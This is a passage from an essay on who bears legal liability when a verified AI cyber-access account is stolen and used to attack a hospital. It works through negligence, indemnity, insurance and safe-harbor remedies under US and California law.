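Suppose the nonprofit that tests human-rights groups' security has Red Team Access and follows all the rules. Malware on a tester's laptop copies her signed-in session. Over a weekend, a thief uses the session to write an exploit, breaks into a hospital and encrypts its records. The hospital spends $8 million on recovery. It also has to divert ambulances, and the delay leaves a patient permanently injured.

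The attacker is the main wrongdoer, both morally and legally. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes the intrusion a crime and lets victims sue the attacker, who may be abroad and impossible to identify. The Act doesn't let victims sue for negligent software design, so claims against the AI company would have to rely mainly on state law.

The **nonprofit** is responsible under its contract but may owe the hospital nothing, because it took reasonable care. In similar cases involving stolen cars, California courts usually don't hold an owner who left the key inside responsible for the thief's driving. In 1955, however, the state's supreme court ruled that a company had a duty to secure an unattended bulldozer, which some young men had started and couldn't stop. The court considered how much harm the machine could do. An account that can be used to write exploits is more like a bulldozer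 than a car, so a court might expect unusual care from its owner.

The **AI company's** responsibility depends on whether it could have detected the misuse. If the thief connected from a new country and named the hospital as a target, the company's monitoring should arguably have flagged the requests. The case against the company is weak if the requests looked like the nonprofit's normal tests.

The **identity verifier** isn't at fault. It matched the right tester to the right passport, and the theft happened later.

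A US federal law from 1997 generally protects unpaid volunteers from personal liability for ordinary carelessness in their work for a nonprofit. It doesn't protect paid staff or the nonprofit itself. It also might not protect a volunteer who got access through her own account, because she would have personally promised to indemnify Anthropic.

#### Who would pay the patient

Suppose a California court finds both the nonprofit and the AI company negligent, and assigns 85% of the fault to the attacker, 10% to the nonprofit and 5% to the AI company. The patient's medical costs and lost earnings total $2 million, and the damages for pain and suffering are $1 million.

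Under California law, she can collect the whole $2 million from any liable defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of the pain-and-suffering damages. If the attacker has disappeared and the nonprofit is bankrupt, the AI company would owe $2.05 million, even though the court assigned it only 5% of the fault. If the nonprofit still had money, the company could ask a court to make the nonprofit contribute, or try to recover the whole sum through the indemnity.

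A nonprofit's indemnity is worth only as much as the nonprofit can pay. Enforcing it could ruin the nonprofit and still leave the company to cover most of the loss.

#### If the nonprofit loses its login carelessly

Suppose instead that the tester saved her login details in a public file and the nonprofit had never turned on the phishing-resistant sign-in it attested to using. The nonprofit would bear much more of the responsibility, because it could easily have prevented the theft and its attestation shows that it knew how. The AI company might share the blame if its systems could have detected the missing protection. Anthropic already keeps some workspaces inactive until they meet its technical requirements.

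#### If the AI company ignores a warning

Now suppose the nonprofit was careful, noticed the theft on Friday night and reported it immediately, as its contract requires. The AI company didn't close the session until Monday, and the thief attacked the hospital on Sunday. The company would then bear more of the responsibility, because it knew about the danger and only it could shut off the thief's access to the model, much like the opioid distributors that released suspicious orders. The ignored report would also help the hospital prove causation, unless the thief already had the exploit by Friday.

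If the AI company had instead warned the nonprofit and received no reply, the nonprofit would bear more of the blame. But the company could still have suspended the account while it waited.

#### If the company approves an impostor

In the last version, the attacker invents a nonprofit instead of stealing access, and the AI company approves it without looking up its registration number. The indemnity is useless because the customer is the criminal. Negligent entrustment and the duty created by screening both fit better than before, because the company's own check failed.

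The identity verifier's responsibility depends on which check failed. If the verifier accepted a forged passport with an obvious flaw, the AI company may be able to recover some of its loss under its contract with the verifier. The hospital would find it harder to sue the verifier directly, because it never relied on the verifier's work. If the passport was genuine and only the organization was fake, the verifier did its job unless the company had also asked it to check the organization.

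A press association or university that had vouched for the impostor should share responsibility only if it vouched carelessly.

### Who should carry the risk

The argument for putting duties on users is that they know things the AI company doesn't. A nonprofit knows which clients have agreed to a test, which laptop a tester uses and whether she left last week. It can also prevent many thefts more easily than anyone else. Feldman and colleagues use similar reasoning when they ask research institutions to vouch for biologists, and they point to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work with dangerous pathogens. Laboratories in that program register, name a responsible official and control daily access, while the government assesses whether individual researchers pose a security risk.

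The opposing view is that AI companies use these duties to pass risk to the people least able to bear it. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, says it is unclear whether Anthropic's program reflects genuine concern for safety or a wish for legal protection. Both motives could be present. Feldman and colleagues list lower risk for model hosts among the benefits of having institutions vouch for researchers.

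A small nonprofit can't negotiate the contract, and one large claim could force the nonprofit to close. The AI company writes the terms, sees patterns across thousands of accounts and can spread losses among all its customers. Feldman and colleagues partly agree, saying that hosts have a separate responsibility to monitor use because an institution can't see what its researchers ask the model.

The users' knowledge is a good reason to require them to secure their accounts, confirm permission and report theft, but not to make them promise an unlimited indemnity. A nonprofit can prevent more thefts if it knows what precautions to take, but raising its potential debt from $50,000 to $5 million won't help it take more care, since either sum might already be more than it owns.

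### Remedies

#### Safe harbors for good-faith research

A safe harbor is a promise that people who follow certain rules won't be punished. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecution by US states or other countries.

An AI company can promise not to sue, ban or seek indemnity from users who test its safeguards or analyze malware in good faith under published rules. This would protect a reporter checking whether a verified tier helps dishonest users. Longpre and colleagues proposed similar protection in 2024 for researchers who evaluate AI models. But a company can't waive the rights of third parties, such as a hospital, and a safe harbor for research doesn't decide who pays when someone steals an account.

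#### Duties scaled to means

A 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they had a security program suitable for their size. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees can qualify with simpler measures, such as password policies and staff training, while larger ones must meet more demanding standards.

AI companies could similarly ask small nonprofits for a few measures, such as phishing-resistant sign-in, a current list of users and prompt reports of theft. A nonprofit that took these measures would have a cap on its indemnity.

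An exploit does as much damage when it comes from a small organization's account as when it comes from a bank's, so organizations with lighter duties should have tighter limits on access. The AI company could also provide some protection itself, for instance by ending sessions when a login moves to an unfamiliar device.

#### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular cost. As an invented example, suppose thieves steal one in 1,000 verified accounts each year and one theft in 20 leads to a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $250 per account per year (0.001 × 0.05 × $5 million). A nonprofit that could never pay the claim might then be able to afford its share of a group policy.

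An ordinary insurance policy may not cover the loss, because many exclude liability that the customer took on by contract, which could include an indemnity. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A customer could also lose coverage by making inaccurate attestations. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a company's cyber policy because the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation.

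AI companies are better placed to arrange insurance because they know how often verified accounts are stolen. They could buy one policy for all their small verified customers, with a deductible large enough to encourage care but small enough to pay. Insurers may still worry that a single flaw in the login system could expose thousands of accounts at once, so the policy would probably need a limit on total payouts.

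#### Company liability for poor screening

Liability would give AI companies a direct financial reason to check applicants properly and act on warnings. It would also compensate some victims when the attacker can't pay. But if a company must pay for the harm done by every attacker it approves and owes nothing when it refuses honest applicants, it will refuse too many of them.

In the earlier example, misuse did nine times as much harm as honest use did good, so the company should have approved anyone whose chance of misuse was below 10%. Suppose the company earns only a tenth of the benefit of honest use but must pay for all the harm. It would then make the most money by lowering that limit to about 1%, and applicants with unusual backgrounds would probably be the first to lose access.

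Courts or lawmakers could reduce this problem by holding companies liable only for careless screening and monitoring. A company would be at fault if it skipped its own published checks, dismissed an alert without a reason or left a session open after its owner reported it stolen. It wouldn't be at fault just because a skilled impostor passed a reasonable check. Someone other than the company should set the minimum standard, so that companies don't benefit from writing weak rules for themselves.

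This kind of liability would work best alongside group insurance and a limited indemnity. In the original hospital case, where everyone took reasonable care, the insurer could compensate the patient and the nonprofit would pay only its deductible. If the company had ignored the nonprofit's report on Friday night, the insurer could recover the money from the company.
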